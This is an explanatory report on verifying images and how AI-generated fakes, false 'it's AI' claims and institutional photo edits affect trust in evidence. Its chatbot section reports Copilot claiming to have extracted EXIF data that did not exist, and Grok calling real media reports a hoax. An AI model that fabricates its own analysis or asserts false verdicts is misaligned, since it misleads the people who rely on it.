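Corrections reveal only the errors that somebody found. Suppose two newsrooms each publish 1,000 verdicts and get 50 wrong. One rechecks its old work and corrects 40, while the other waits for complaints and corrects 5. Judged by corrections alone, the careful newsroom would seem eight times as error-prone.

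In *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies and found no shared benchmark for comparing AI systems used in open-source and cyber investigations. Fourteen studies dealt mainly with collecting material and only six with verifying it. Researchers had measured how often a system invented facts in only one case, where the rate was 4% under favourable conditions that others cannot reproduce.

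Studies of working fact-checkers tend to ask about their tools. Milner and colleagues, who described the verification browser extension, surveyed 72 people at a fact-checking conference. Respondents rated the new assistant 3.56 out of 5. The researchers also watched professionals verify material with it to learn whether it was useful, but they did not set out to measure how many verdicts were correct.

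### Where the 9% figure comes from

The 9% figure that circulates as an error rate for open-source intelligence (OSINT) rests on a description that the original study does not support. Palmieri and colleagues write that the study measured "a 9% misinformation base rate" in 1.96 million tweets from 48 professional OSINT communities.

Niu, Stillman and Kruspe (2025), in *OSINT*, analysed tweets about the war in Ukraine posted by about 1,040 users from January 2022 to July 2023. The paper does not describe these users as professionals. The collection began with a search for "OSINT" alongside "Ukraine" or "Russia" and grew by adding accounts linked through retweets and mentions, so a user could be included for talking to investigators. *A dataset of Open Source Intelligence (OSINT) Tweets about the Russo-Ukrainian war* (2024), which introduced the collection, says the data does not fully represent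 the OSINT sphere on Twitter.

Niu and colleagues ran the text of 1.6 million of these tweets through two ready-made classifiers and averaged the scores, which range from 0 (fake) to 1 (real). Judging by its name, one classifier was built to detect COVID-19 misinformation. About 65.1% of tweets scored above 0.66, 25.7% fell in the middle, and 9.2% scored below 0.33, which is where the 9% comes from.

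Nobody checked whether those tweets were false, and the researchers acknowledge that the task is difficult without known answers. They also removed digits and links beforehand, so a tweet with the right date and one with the wrong date could be identical by the time the software classified them. If the classifiers wrongly flagged 9% of true tweets, they would have produced much the same figure with no misinformation present. The 9% is the share of tweets that two programs classified as worded like misinformation. The study left images for future work, so this figure doesn't measure how often investigators misjudge them.

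### Lay viewers

In experiments on ordinary viewers, researchers know which images are real. They typically show people a mixture of photographs and AI-generated pictures and ask which are which. If there are equal numbers of each, guessing gets about 50% right.

How accurately people identify AI images in a study depends heavily on which images the researchers choose. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 users averaged 54% on 120 images chosen to be difficult. Participants in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) did better, correctly judging 76% of AI images and 74% of photographs, but their accuracy on individual AI images ranged from 32% to 99%. Faces are especially hard. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) found nine studies that measured human accuracy on photorealistic fake faces, and in many of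 them untrained viewers did little better than chance.

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) ran the test closest to official images in *Can You Trust What You See?*, a study of evidence in legal disputes. They collected 200 genuine photographs of things such as damaged cars, faulty goods and receipts, then had six image generators produce a counterpart of each. The 136 lay participants each judged 10 real and 10 AI-generated pictures. They were right 64.8% of the time, mistaking 34.6% of the AI images for real and 35.8% of the real ones for AI-generated.

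Accuracy varied most with the generator. Participants recognised 93.0% of the fake pictures from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. They called 51.3% of the genuine receipts fake, perhaps because people have learned to distrust text in images. The fastest fifth of judgements were 72.0% correct and the slowest fifth 60.6%, probably because people spent more time on harder pictures.

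In the earlier example, 200 of 10,000 official images were altered. Viewers with the error rates that Tan and colleagues measured would flag about 131 of the altered images and about 3,500 of the unaltered ones, so fewer than 4% of the images they flagged would be altered.

These figures do not apply directly to investigators. The AI pictures were wholly generated, and hybrid images are probably harder to spot. But the participants saw each picture alone and could not zoom in, while investigators can search for earlier copies, compare other views and ask the publisher.

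### Professionals and crowds

Few studies have tested people who judge images for a living. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 US government intelligence analysts. Each judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute lesson on the common faults of AI images, and then judged 40 more. One group saw image set A before the lesson and set B after, and the other group saw them in the opposite order.

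The paper reports that the lesson raised accuracy by 9 percentage points, from 72% to about 82%, mainly because analysts accepted more real photographs as real. The 9-point figure is misleading because it is the difference between the two groups' improvements. Both groups took the same lesson, so subtracting one improvement from the other cancels out the lesson's effect and leaves mostly the difference in difficulty between the two sets of images.

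The average of the two groups, calculated from the paper's estimates, was about 70% before the lesson and 76% after it. By that calculation, the analysts caught more AI images but called real photographs AI-generated almost as often as before.

Before the lesson, analysts with more than a year of experience in digital forensics averaged 73.9%, about the same as those with less than a year (74.5%). Analysts with no background in the field averaged 62.7%. Each group had only about ten people. Members of the public had scored about 75% on the larger collection the images came from.

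Groups of volunteers make similar mistakes. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where people judge pictures, videos and audio together. Some users post material whose origin they know, and a bot summarises the comments before revealing the answer. On 285 such posts, the group's verdict was right 72.3% of the time. It called 55 of 166 real items AI-generated and missed 24 of 119 AI items.

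| Who judged | AI items recognised | Real items called AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lay viewers, *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* | 76% | 26% |
| Lay viewers, Tan and colleagues | 65% | 36% |
| Reddit group, Elmas | 80% | 33% |
| Intelligence analysts before the lesson, Kamali and colleagues | 78% | 36% |
| Intelligence analysts after the lesson, Kamali and colleagues | 86% | 33% |

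The rows are based on different pictures, so they can't be used to rank the groups. But in every row, people rejected at least a quarter of the real material. So when a crowd calls an official image such as a police photograph fake, it may just be making this ordinary error.

Most Reddit comments judged the picture by how it looked. Only 4% tried to trace the item to its source, although such evidence appeared in the bot's summaries 4.3 times as often as in individual comments. The forum's figures are uncertain because users choose what to post and may prefer items that will fool people.

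### Chatbots

People increasingly ask a chatbot instead. In a 2025 test published by CJR, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave seven chatbots ten photographs by professional photojournalists and asked about authenticity, location, date and source. The chatbots did better on places than on dates. Only 14 of 280 answers, or 5%, gave the correct location, date and photographer. GPT-5, the best of them, did so just over a quarter of the time.

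Every chatbot called at least one of the real photographs AI-generated, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high did so for six of the ten. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza because it had not found the picture in the press, although news organisations had published all ten pictures widely. Some verdicts changed when the researchers submitted a screenshot instead of the downloaded file.

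The chatbots also misread genuine pictures and misidentified people. One model mistook a kitchen wrecked by an earthquake in Morocco for one shelled in Ukraine, because the same description fitted both. Most took Pope Leo XIV for one of his predecessors and so got the date wrong. Microsoft's Copilot claimed to have extracted EXIF data from a screenshot that contained none. It concluded that a "John Smith" had taken the photograph in Moscow, though it showed an earthquake scene in Myanmar.

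The Tow Center used only real photographs, so its test could not show how often chatbots accept fakes. Tan and colleagues tested that by giving all 1,400 of their pictures to four models: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL. None called a real photograph fake, but they recognised only 32% to 58% of the AI images. They recognised an average of 5.9% of the pictures from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google also makes, recognised 7% of them.

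The two studies seem to contradict each other about real photographs, but their tests differed. Tan and colleagues used newer models and pictures of everyday objects, and asked the models to judge the image alone. The chatbots tested by the Tow Center could search the web and misinterpret a failed search, and dramatic news photographs may look more suspicious than a picture of a scratched car. Making no mistakes on 200 real photographs also doesn't guarantee that a model never rejects one, because a model that wrongly rejected 1.5% of real photographs would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting all 200 right.

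A chatbot's verdict of "real" gives an investigator almost no evidence that a picture is genuine if it could have come from a strong generator. In this test, the models called all the genuine photographs real, but also about 94% of the Gemini-3-Pro-Image fakes. Asking a second chatbot helps little because the four models tended to make the same mistakes. Their stated confidence was misleading, since they were less accurate when they claimed to be more certain. The human participants' confidence did rise with their accuracy.

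Chatbots also misjudged images outside the laboratory. According to an AFP report carried by RNZ (2025), Gemini and Copilot both judged a picture of a protest genuine, although Gemini had generated it. A watermark check might have caught this if the watermark survived. EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* reports that during the Iran war, Grok claimed for hours that a picture was old and called media reports a hoax, and that users who had asked it to verify the image relied on the answer.

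### AI-made pictures in newsrooms during the Iran war

Professional newsrooms accepted fakes in the same war. Baig and Kietzmann (2026), in *Fact check*, traced one group of pictures for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW). The Iranian agency SalamPix supplied them to the French agency Abaca Press, which passed them to other agencies' databases, from which newsrooms took them. Each recipient could assume that someone earlier had checked them.

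In early March 2026 the Dutch news agency ANP removed about 1,000 Iran-related photographs from its database, though it suspected only some of them of being fake. The Dutch news service RTL Nieuws found that it had used three AI-generated images. The German magazine Der Spiegel and DW also found that they had published SalamPix fakes. The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media* says that "numerous other German media outlets" did the same, but gives no total. It also reports that a forensics company judged three of five images likely to be AI-generated.

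No one has published a full count of the outlets or pictures involved, so we can't calculate an error rate from the affair. DW receives an average of 140,000 agency images a day, so no one can spend long on each. The search also found a distorted picture that supposedly showed a protest in November 2022. It had apparently gone unchallenged for more than three years, until a scandal about other pictures prompted a review.

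Other pictures showed real events with invented detail, so confirming that the event happened would not expose the alteration. *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war* (2026), an AFP report published by Dawn, describes a photograph of a US pilot kneeling before a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from his jet. Media outlets published it although the pilot appeared to have four fingers on each hand. AFP's fact-checkers found a SynthID watermark in the image.

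Public bodies also issued fakes. EBU Spotlight reports that the Iranian embassy in Austria published a picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag, which Google's checker confirmed was made with Google's AI.

Sometimes it is sensible to act before knowing whether an image is real. After a minor earthquake in England in December 2025, an account posted an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Kamali and colleagues recount that Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains until inspectors had checked the bridge, delaying 32 services. Wrongly dismissing a picture of real damage as fake could have done far more harm than those delays.

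### Which errors generative AI has made more common

The evidence is strongest for mistakes about whether an image is authentic. Generative AI has added convincing fakes, some of which passed through several professional agencies. The problem could get worse, because in a test by Tan and colleagues, viewers who caught almost every picture from one current generator could only guess with pictures from another.

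False accusations against real pictures also appear to be rising. Elmas found that the odds of the Reddit group calling a real item AI-generated rose by about 16% a month between May 2025 and April 2026. Over that period the group caught somewhat more of the AI items, and its overall accuracy did not change significantly. The most likely explanation is that its members became more suspicious of everything, not better at telling real items from AI-generated ones. The trend comes from one forum of enthusiasts and 166 real items, but measurements of the same community over time are rare.

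Misreading genuine pictures is an older problem that does not require AI. During the Iran war, PolitiFact found people passing off a 2023 Reuters photograph of a Hezbollah exercise and video of a 2015 explosion in Tianjin, China, as new. Peterka and Bohacek (2025), in *Dataset of News Articles with Provenance Metadata*, call out-of-context and misattributed pictures the leading form of media manipulation, but they state this as background and do not count cases. Chatbots have given people a new way to make the mistake, as Grok did, but they also help some investigators find the correct location. No study shows whether the total number of misreadings has risen or fallen.

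The evidence on wrong identifications consists of a few cases and a plausible mechanism. An AI-invented face helped link Steve Grove to a shooting he had nothing to do with, and chatbots misidentified a pope whose picture was widely in the news. Cooper and Farid measured how much AI-completed faces differ from the real ones, but nobody has counted how many people have been accused because of such pictures.

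## Whether the public believes the findings

An investigator can be right about an official image and still fail to convince people. Few readers repeat the analysis, so most have to decide whom to trust, and someone may be telling them the evidence is fake.

### Experiments on the liar's dividend

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit of calling real evidence fake. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022 to test whether it exists. Participants either read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had made an embarrassing or insensitive remark. Most then read a reply that the researchers had written for the politician. Some replies called the story misinformation and appealed to general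 uncertainty about what is true, while others blamed political opponents for the story.

The table gives the change in support for the politician in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people's answers vary.

| Evidence of the scandal | Politician's reply | Compared with | Change in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Misinformation claim, appealing to uncertainty | No reply | +0.17 SD |
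| Text | Misinformation claim, blaming opponents | No reply | +0.21 SD |
| Text | Misinformation claim, appealing to uncertainty | Apology | +0.10 SD |
| Text | Simple denial | Apology | No significant change |
| Video | Deepfake claim, appealing to uncertainty | No reply | No significant change in two tests |
| Video | Deepfake claim, blaming opponents | No reply | No significant change in 2021, +0.14 SD in 2022 |

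A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would lift the average participant's support above that of about 58% of people who saw no reply. In the first experiment, 44% of those who read about the scandal and saw no reply opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a reply calling the story misinformation.

The claims also made some people doubt what had happened. In the last text experiment, participants read a true report of the politician's remark. Among those who saw no reply, 44% believed that the politician had made it, compared with 36% after the appeal to uncertainty and 35% after the attack on opponents. Earlier experiments, which asked about belief less precisely, found no significant change.

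It is less clear that the liar's dividend depends on modern fakery. Claiming misinformation helped politicians slightly more than a simple denial did, but the 0.06 SD difference could easily be chance. Schiff and colleagues also found that a fact-check could cancel the politician's gain, although the gain in that test was only 0.08 SD.

The video results are reassuring, but they date from before convincing video generators were widely available. *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) did find a clear effect for video in an experiment run in early 2024. The 182 participants in Germany, mostly students, watched genuine footage of one of two US state politicians slurring their words, along with an allegation of drunkenness. They then read either an apology or a statement that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the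 politicians' leadership ability at about 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.0 among those who read the apology, a gap of roughly one standard deviation.

Part of that gap probably reflects the damage done by the confession itself, since an apology for slurred speech comes closer to proving that somebody was drunk than the slurred speech does. This is consistent with the researchers' analysis, in which a stronger belief that the video was manipulated accounted for only 0.20 of the total difference of 1.22 points. Participants who watched one of the two videos and then read an apology for it were on average still undecided about whether it was manipulated.

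People can lose trust in a real video even when they doubt the accusation against it. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed 788 Dutch participants a real video of the politician Frans Timmermans discussing EU climate policy. Some then saw an invented fact-check that called the video either inaccurate or a deepfake. Participants found the deepfake accusation less credible than the milder one, but both lowered the video's credibility by similar amounts. The effect lasted at least three days, and people who first saw the accusation after three days also trusted the video less. Support for the policy did not change.

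The size of the effect is uncertain because one of the three groups that had not yet seen any accusation also rated the video rather low. But the experiment used a fake fact-check, a format that investigators rely on themselves. Anyone who wants to discredit a real finding can imitate that format.

### Real footage dismissed as AI

Officials were calling real pictures fake before generative AI. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying, "I have seen fake photos that date back to 2012". He did not have to show that any of the new pictures was false.

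*“That’s AI” (It Isn’t)*, a 2026 article in the newsletter The Present Age, recounts that Donald Trump called footage of Ronald Reagan defending free trade "probably AI", although it came from the US National Archives. He said the same of another embarrassing video, which his press team had told reporters was real. He also said that if something really bad happened, he might "have to just blame AI".

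Falsely claiming that a real recording is AI-generated does not always convince the public. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that a leaked recording of him and other political figures was AI-generated, but investigations found it authentic. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, classified 105 of the most-liked comments under his post on X and found that 1.9% believed him and 91.4% expressed distrust. Some commenters gave technical reasons, such as overlapping voices that they thought AI could not yet produce, while others pointed to his reputation.

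Commenters also rejected a recording that really was AI-generated, in which Sudan's army chief seemed to discuss attacking civilians. Of 106 comments, 82.1% expressed distrust of the post. Only about a tenth of the reasons Mohamed recorded concerned AI, while 37% concerned the person who posted the recording. People were mostly right both times, largely because they distrusted the source, but the same habit would lead them to reject a genuine recording from somebody they disliked. The sample is small, and the most-liked comments may not represent the wider public.

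Members of the public also dismiss real footage when no official has told them to. Four days after federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, The News Movement published video of an earlier confrontation, which its crew had filmed on 13 January. It shows him kicking out the tail light of the agents' car before an agent pulls him to the ground. BBC journalists found a 97% match using facial recognition software, Pretti's family confirmed that the man was him, and a local lawyer had separately filmed the same incident.

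Many commenters still called the video AI. One refused to accept it without testimony under oath from the person who filmed it and at least one other witness. The Present Age article argues that saying "it's AI" lets people reject unwelcome evidence while sounding careful. The comments it quotes seem to come mostly from critics of the agents, for whom the video was unwelcome, but the article does not count them. Some of the commenters may have been honestly mistaken, since viewers in the studies of lay judgement called at least a quarter of real material AI-generated.

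Doubting the video at first was also reasonable, because AI-made images of the shooting were circulating that week, including a clip with an invented muzzle flash from Pretti's gun. That doubt was much harder to justify after his family confirmed the video.

Mohamed uses the term "perceived deepfake" for real material that people wrongly take to be AI-generated, whether or not anyone has lied about it. Hameleers and Marquart give an example from March 2022, when supporters of Ukraine called a genuine video of Vladimir Putin a deepfake because of a visual glitch near his hand. Echo Live's *Irish study finds ‘deepfakes’ from Ukraine war undermining trust in conflict footage* reports that much of the misinformation in the study came from people labelling real media as deepfakes.

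Warnings about fakes may make this worse. The Irish researchers concluded that awareness campaigns could undermine trust in legitimate videos. *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*, by Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht, describes an experiment in which people received feedback on how well they had spotted deepfakes. This feedback did not make them more accurate, but it made them more suspicious of the videos that followed.

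Public bodies can lose credibility in the same way. Schiff and colleagues write that an attempted coup in Gabon was partly spurred by a claim that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake. After the White House published the altered arrest photograph, Michael Spikes, who studies news literacy at Northwestern University, told Huamani that such posts were eroding the trust people should have in government information. That is an expert's opinion, not a measurement, but a government that has published one altered picture has given people a reason to doubt its genuine ones.

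### How investigators try to earn belief

Investigators try to make their work easy to check by linking to the original posts, marking the features that match a map and publishing the aligned footage, as Bellingcat did with the Pretti videos. Readers can then judge each step separately. Some investigators also state how confident they are in each claim, as Dill and colleagues did when they rated how likely it was that each cloud in the Russian satellite picture had been altered.

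Links break when people delete posts, so investigators also need records. The Berkeley Protocol recommends documenting what they collect, including its web address, a capture of the page, and who saved it and when. It also recommends calculating a hash of each file, which would reveal any later change. These records cannot show that a picture was genuine when it was first posted, but they protect investigators against the accusation that they altered it.

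In September 2023, researchers at Swansea University tested how jurors respond to such evidence. Mock jurors watched a recording of a fictional trial that included a real video of an air strike in Yemen. According to the university's *TRUE project holds landmark mock trial to test jurors trust*, Bellingcat had verified the video, but nobody could call the person who filmed it as a witness. Jenkins and colleagues report that the jurors generally accepted it as authentic because they trusted the expert witness. They worried more about the unknown source than about deepfakes, though that might be different now.

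Judges seem to have similar concerns. *Judge and Jury Perceptions of Open Source Evidence* (McDermott Rees and Hausknecht, 2026), which drew on the mock trial and interviews with international judges, found that judges and jurors both wanted corroboration, considered whether the source might be biased, and relied heavily on experts. Jenkins and colleagues found few real trials in which a party suggested that genuine evidence might be a deepfake, and the argument failed in all of them. One was the trial of Guy Reffitt, who took part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

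Bellingcat and the legal group GLAN have also tested their method in a mock hearing under the evidence rules of England and Wales. Bellingcat's *Mock Hearings* describes a case about a real video of an air strike in Sana'a, Yemen, in May 2018, in which witnesses and experts were cross-examined and a judge gave a ruling. Social media users are unlikely to examine a finding that closely, so careful records probably persuade them mainly through journalists and experts who have checked the work.

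### Whether openness and corrections change trust

The evidence that openness persuades ordinary readers is mixed. Nieman Lab's *Want to build trust with readers?* (2019) reported a University of Texas at Austin study in which a box explaining how journalists had approached a story seemed to raise trust. Cronkite News Lab's *We tested transparency reporting* (2019) found that when a broadcast included the reporting process, viewers better understood why journalists had covered the story as they did and were more willing to come back. Both results depend on people noticing the explanation, and Nieman Lab's *Maybe greater transparency can increase trust in news* (2020) reported that most people skip the box.

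Koliska (2022), in *Trust and Journalistic Transparency Online*, also ran two experiments, and the first suggested that transparency in its current form may not increase trust. These studies tested news stories in general. Visual investigations may differ because their method is often the story itself, and readers can check whether two pictures match.

In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues report an experiment in which people read simulated Twitter feeds where a news organisation sometimes retracted a false story. Retractions improved the accuracy of readers' beliefs more than information from third parties did, but they lowered trust in the organisation. A 2023 summary of the same title by News Co/Lab, one of the research partners, gives the number of people surveyed as 2,862.

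Readers can reasonably trust a newsroom a little less after a correction, since they have just learned that it made a mistake. But a newsroom that hides its errors avoids that loss of trust unless somebody else exposes them. Investigators who publish corrections, as several newsrooms did after the Al-Ahli explosion, therefore lose some trust because of a practice that makes them more reliable.

Correcting other people's errors can also reduce trust. *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* reports two experiments in Chile with 1,472 people. Fact-checks reduced false beliefs regardless of their format or how much they explained about their methods. But people who read them trusted the news less and thought the media more biased, especially when the fact-check contradicted a claim that suited their politics. PsyPost's *People trust journalists less when they debunk misinformation*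 describes a related study and suggests that journalists could give more detail and avoid attention-grabbing "debunking" language.

These results suggest that when investigators show that a government has altered a picture, the government's supporters may accept the finding and still trust the investigators less. Openness about methods did not prevent this in Chile.

### Disagreements within the field

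Jack Sapoch of Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, told Columbia Journalism Review that Twitter used to host collaborative open-source work, but Elon Musk's arrival changed what the site rewarded. He said people now often just disagree with an investigation, and work that once seemed neutral now looks partisan. That reaction does not make a finding wrong, but it is partly justified if investigators examine only one side's pictures.

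Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual forensics at the Guardian, thinks investigators share the blame. She calls work "OSINT theater" when it shows off skills and loses sight of holding people to account. She also criticises "grifters" who spread unverified videos of conflicts they know little about. Her complaint is a good reason to show every step, because an elaborate animation can look rigorous without letting the reader check anything. A plain link to the source video may be more useful.

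Emily Tripp, who directs Airwars, is concerned about unequal funding. Open-source investigation was supposed to be something anyone could do, but the New York Times can spend far more on it than a non-profit can, and has access to the best satellite pictures. Audiences see the results side by side, in the same visual style, so a small group with sound evidence may look less convincing than a large newsroom with better graphics.

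James Harkin, director of the Centre for Investigative Journalism, argues that half-truths are a larger problem than fake images. The genuine video of Pretti's earlier confrontation is a good example. Trump shared it and then reposted a sarcastic message calling Pretti "a peaceful protestor". Proving the video real did not show whether kicking a car eleven days earlier had anything to do with the shooting. Harkin also worries that journalists will not check such half-truths properly because conflicts now move so fast.

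Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat argues for publishing quickly. He says that people shared Bellingcat's synchronised video of the Pretti shooting in online arguments, and that it informed journalists who were questioning the White House. Once an official account has spread, a finding has to change people's minds, which is harder than informing them. But the Dutch experiment suggests that publishing first does not protect real footage from later accusations that it is fake, and investigators who made an early mistake would lose trust when they corrected it. Publishing quickly is easiest to defend when there is as much evidence as there was in Minneapolis.

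Imogen Piper of the Washington Post thinks that proving something real is now harder than proving it fake, because investigators are showing people evidence that they increasingly distrust. It is also harder because one impossible detail can expose a fake, while a sceptic can still dismiss a real picture that passes every test as the work of a skilful forger. Alexa Koenig, who directs the Investigations Lab at Berkeley's Human Rights Center, doubts that the old signals of legitimacy still work and expects research on viewers' biases to become important.

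Piper's answer is to work with reporters on the ground who can corroborate what the pictures show. This addresses the mock jurors' main worry, because a reporter at the scene can often find out who was holding the camera.

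## Getting the original file from the institution

The institution can know what happened to a picture after it was taken, because it may hold the original file, the processing history, the tool and prompt, and the name of the editor. A reporter at the scene can find out who took the picture, but not what was done to it afterwards.

Anyone who has the original file can overlay it on the published copy and see what changed. The processing history explains the changes, as the FBI's account of the Epstein video did when it identified the missing footage as padding. The prompt, the written instruction to an AI tool, shows what the editor wanted. The false logo on the guitar was the tool's error if someone in the Auckland police typed "sharpen this photo", but deliberate if they typed "add a logo", and the pixels could look the same either way. Running the prompt again would not settle which it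 was, because a generative model gives a different picture each time. The editor's name matters because only that person can explain what they knew.

These records are easy to lose. If a press officer edits a picture with a personal chatbot account, the force may have no copy of the prompt.

### The pictures of Ali Shoeib

On 28 March 2026 an Israeli air strike hit a car on the Jezzine highway in southern Lebanon and killed three journalists, according to CPJ's *Israeli strike on media car targets, kills 3 journalists in south Lebanon* (2026). They were Ali Shoeib (also spelled Shuaib or Shoaib), Fatima Ftouni of the channel Al Mayadeen, and her brother Mohammad, a cameraman. Shoeib had worked for nearly 30 years for Al-Manar, a channel affiliated with the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah. In its statement *Lebanon* (2026), the International Press Institute describes the car as clearly marked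 as a press vehicle.

The Israeli military said it had targeted Shoeib because he belonged to Hezbollah's elite Radwan Force and used journalism as a cover. It also accused him of exposing Israeli troop positions. On X it posted a picture of him split down the middle. Truthout's *Israel Admits It Used Faked Photo* (2026) describes one half as showing him in colour with a press vest, microphone and baseball cap, and the other in black and white with a uniform and a camouflage hat. The caption read, "Turns out the 'press vest' was just a cover for terror."

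The next day Trey Yingst of Fox News asked the military where the photograph came from. It replied, "Unfortunately there isn't really a picture of it, it was Photoshopped", according to Mediaite's *IDF Released ‘Photoshopped’ Image of Journalist Wearing Military Clothes*.

Also on 29 March, a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, posted a grainy picture of a man in fatigues beside a tank. He called it an "unedited photo" of Shoeib in Hezbollah uniform and acknowledged that the earlier picture had been "edited", as AFP's *Foreign media group slams Israel military over AI image* (2026) reports. The tank picture is hard to reconcile with the answer to Fox News. The press officer who gave that answer may not have known about it, or may have meant only that the uniformed half of the split picture had no source. The military could have cleared this up by saying when and how it obtained the tank picture.

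The military did not do so. L'Orient Today's *Israeli attack on journalists* (2026) reports that when reporters asked for evidence on 30 March, the military answered, "No what we have is what we can state". On 15 April the Foreign Press Association, which represents hundreds of journalists in Israel and the Palestinian territories, accused the military of circulating a "fake" image to discredit Shoeib. The association acknowledged that the army had issued a clarification but said the picture "never should have been distributed". When AFP asked for a response, the military referred the agency to Shoshani's post of 29 March.

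Reports differ on whether the editor of the split picture used AI. The association complained of an "inappropriate use of artificial intelligence", and AFP calls the picture both "AI-generated" and "photoshopped". France 24's *Israeli military admit to posting AI photo of Lebanese journalist it killed* (2026) calls it an AI photo in the title, but France 24's *Press association denounces Israel’s use of altered image to depict slain journalist* (2026), published a day later, mentions only Photoshop. OECD's *Israeli Military Uses AI-Generated Image to Justify Killing Lebanese Journalist* (2026), an AI-incident database entry with an AI-written summary, states as fact that the military used AI.

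The military described the picture only as "Photoshopped" and "edited". Neither word rules out AI, since Photoshop has had generative tools since 2023 and many people use its name for any kind of editing. The picture was certainly altered, but the public evidence does not show how. Headlines that mention AI go beyond what the military admitted.

Outsiders could have exposed the split picture without the admission. AFP describes the uniformed half as an altered version of the photograph beside it, and a man photographed separately in two sets of clothes would not hold exactly the same pose. An investigator could have overlaid the halves, or searched for the press photograph and compared it with both halves.

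The tank picture was much harder to test. Investigators could search for earlier copies, identify the type of tank and the uniform, try to match the background to a place, and ask people who knew Shoeib whether they recognised him. The picture's poor quality limits all of these methods. If a man 1.75 metres tall is 200 pixels high in a picture, his face is about 17 pixels wide, which is too few for a reliable identification.

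Without the file, nobody outside the military could establish the photograph's date, who took it or how the military got it. They also couldn't check the claim that it was "unedited", which might mean only that the press office had changed nothing since receiving it. A sharp, dated original would have answered these questions, but it would not have shown whether the military's allegations against Shoeib were true. Reporters who travel with fighters sometimes wear military clothing, and an old photograph would be weak evidence of what he was doing in March 2026. IPI still considered that the military had presented no evidence for its allegations.

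The New Arab's *Israeli army admits photshopping image of slain Lebanese journalist* (2026) cites a +972 Magazine investigation that reported that a "Legitimization Cell" in the Israeli military looked for Gaza journalists it could portray as undercover Hamas operatives. This is a reason to ask for better evidence, though it doesn't prove that the tank picture is false. Outsiders can sometimes test such claims without any file. According to Truthout, which is openly critical of Israel, the military claimed that the Al Jazeera journalist Ismail al-Ghoul, whom it killed in 2024, had received a Hamas rank in 2007, when he was ten years old.

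### What institutions disclosed

The table compares the Shoeib picture with five earlier cases.

| Image | How the alteration came to light | What the institution admitted | Original released? | Policy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auckland guitar | Facebook users noticed the wrong logo | Staff used AI "to enhance the focus" | RNZ asked for it; no release reported | None reported; existing rules already called for a label |
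| Vancouver drug seizure | Commenters noticed wrong numbers on banknotes | Software had removed names | Yes, cropped | None reported |
| Levy Armstrong's arrest | Comparison with the version Noem had posted | No account of the edit; officials called it a meme | Noem's version was already public, but not the camera file | None; officials promised more "memes" |
| Trump–Xi arrival | Comparison with press photographs | Nothing by 25 September 2026 | No release reported | None reported |
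| Epstein jail video | Metadata, and a cursor on screen | The editing steps, in documents released in 2026 | A longer version; the FBI had destroyed its master copy | None reported |
| Ali Shoeib | A reporter's question | The split picture was "Photoshopped" | No | None reported |

Only the Vancouver police replaced an altered picture with the original photograph. The Martin County sheriff changed his practice the most when he stopped using AI on such pictures. The table includes only alterations that somebody noticed, so it cannot show how often institutions admit to altering pictures.

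The admissions also differ in value, because outsiders could check the FBI's account against metadata they had already read, while the White House offered no facts to check. Reporters had asked about a photograph, but according to The Intercept, the White House spokesman's post attacked people who "reflexively defend perpetrators of heinous crimes".

### Public records requests

Freedom-of-information laws let people ask public bodies for the records they hold, which can include image files. Someone who asks for "the photograph" may get a PDF or another compressed copy, so it is better to ask for the file in its native format with its metadata, along with edited versions, project files, prompts and accompanying messages.

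American courts have supported requests for metadata. In *Lake v. City of Phoenix* (2009), a police officer suspected that a supervisor had backdated some notes and asked for the data embedded in the electronic file. The Arizona Supreme Court ruled that when a public body keeps a record electronically, the metadata is subject to disclosure too. Prompts can also be public records. In 2025, reporters in Washington State obtained city employees' ChatGPT conversations through records requests.

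New Zealand's Official Information Act gives public bodies 20 working days to decide on a request, and a journalist's question counts as a request even if it does not mention the Act. The police therefore had to give RNZ a decision on the unaltered guitar photograph by about mid-October 2026. They could still have refused, but they would have had to give a reason, and RNZ could have complained to the Ombudsman, an independent official who can inspect the withheld file.

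The law would have helped less with the two White House pictures. The US Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies but not the president's immediate staff. The Presidential Records Act, as written, lets the public start requesting a president's records five years after he leaves office, so a request for Trump's would have to wait until at least January 2034. But the Homeland Security secretary posted Levy Armstrong's photograph first, and her department is an agency, so a requester could ask it for the camera file and any messages in which staff sent the picture to the White House. Those would show what the White House received, but not what its staff did with it.

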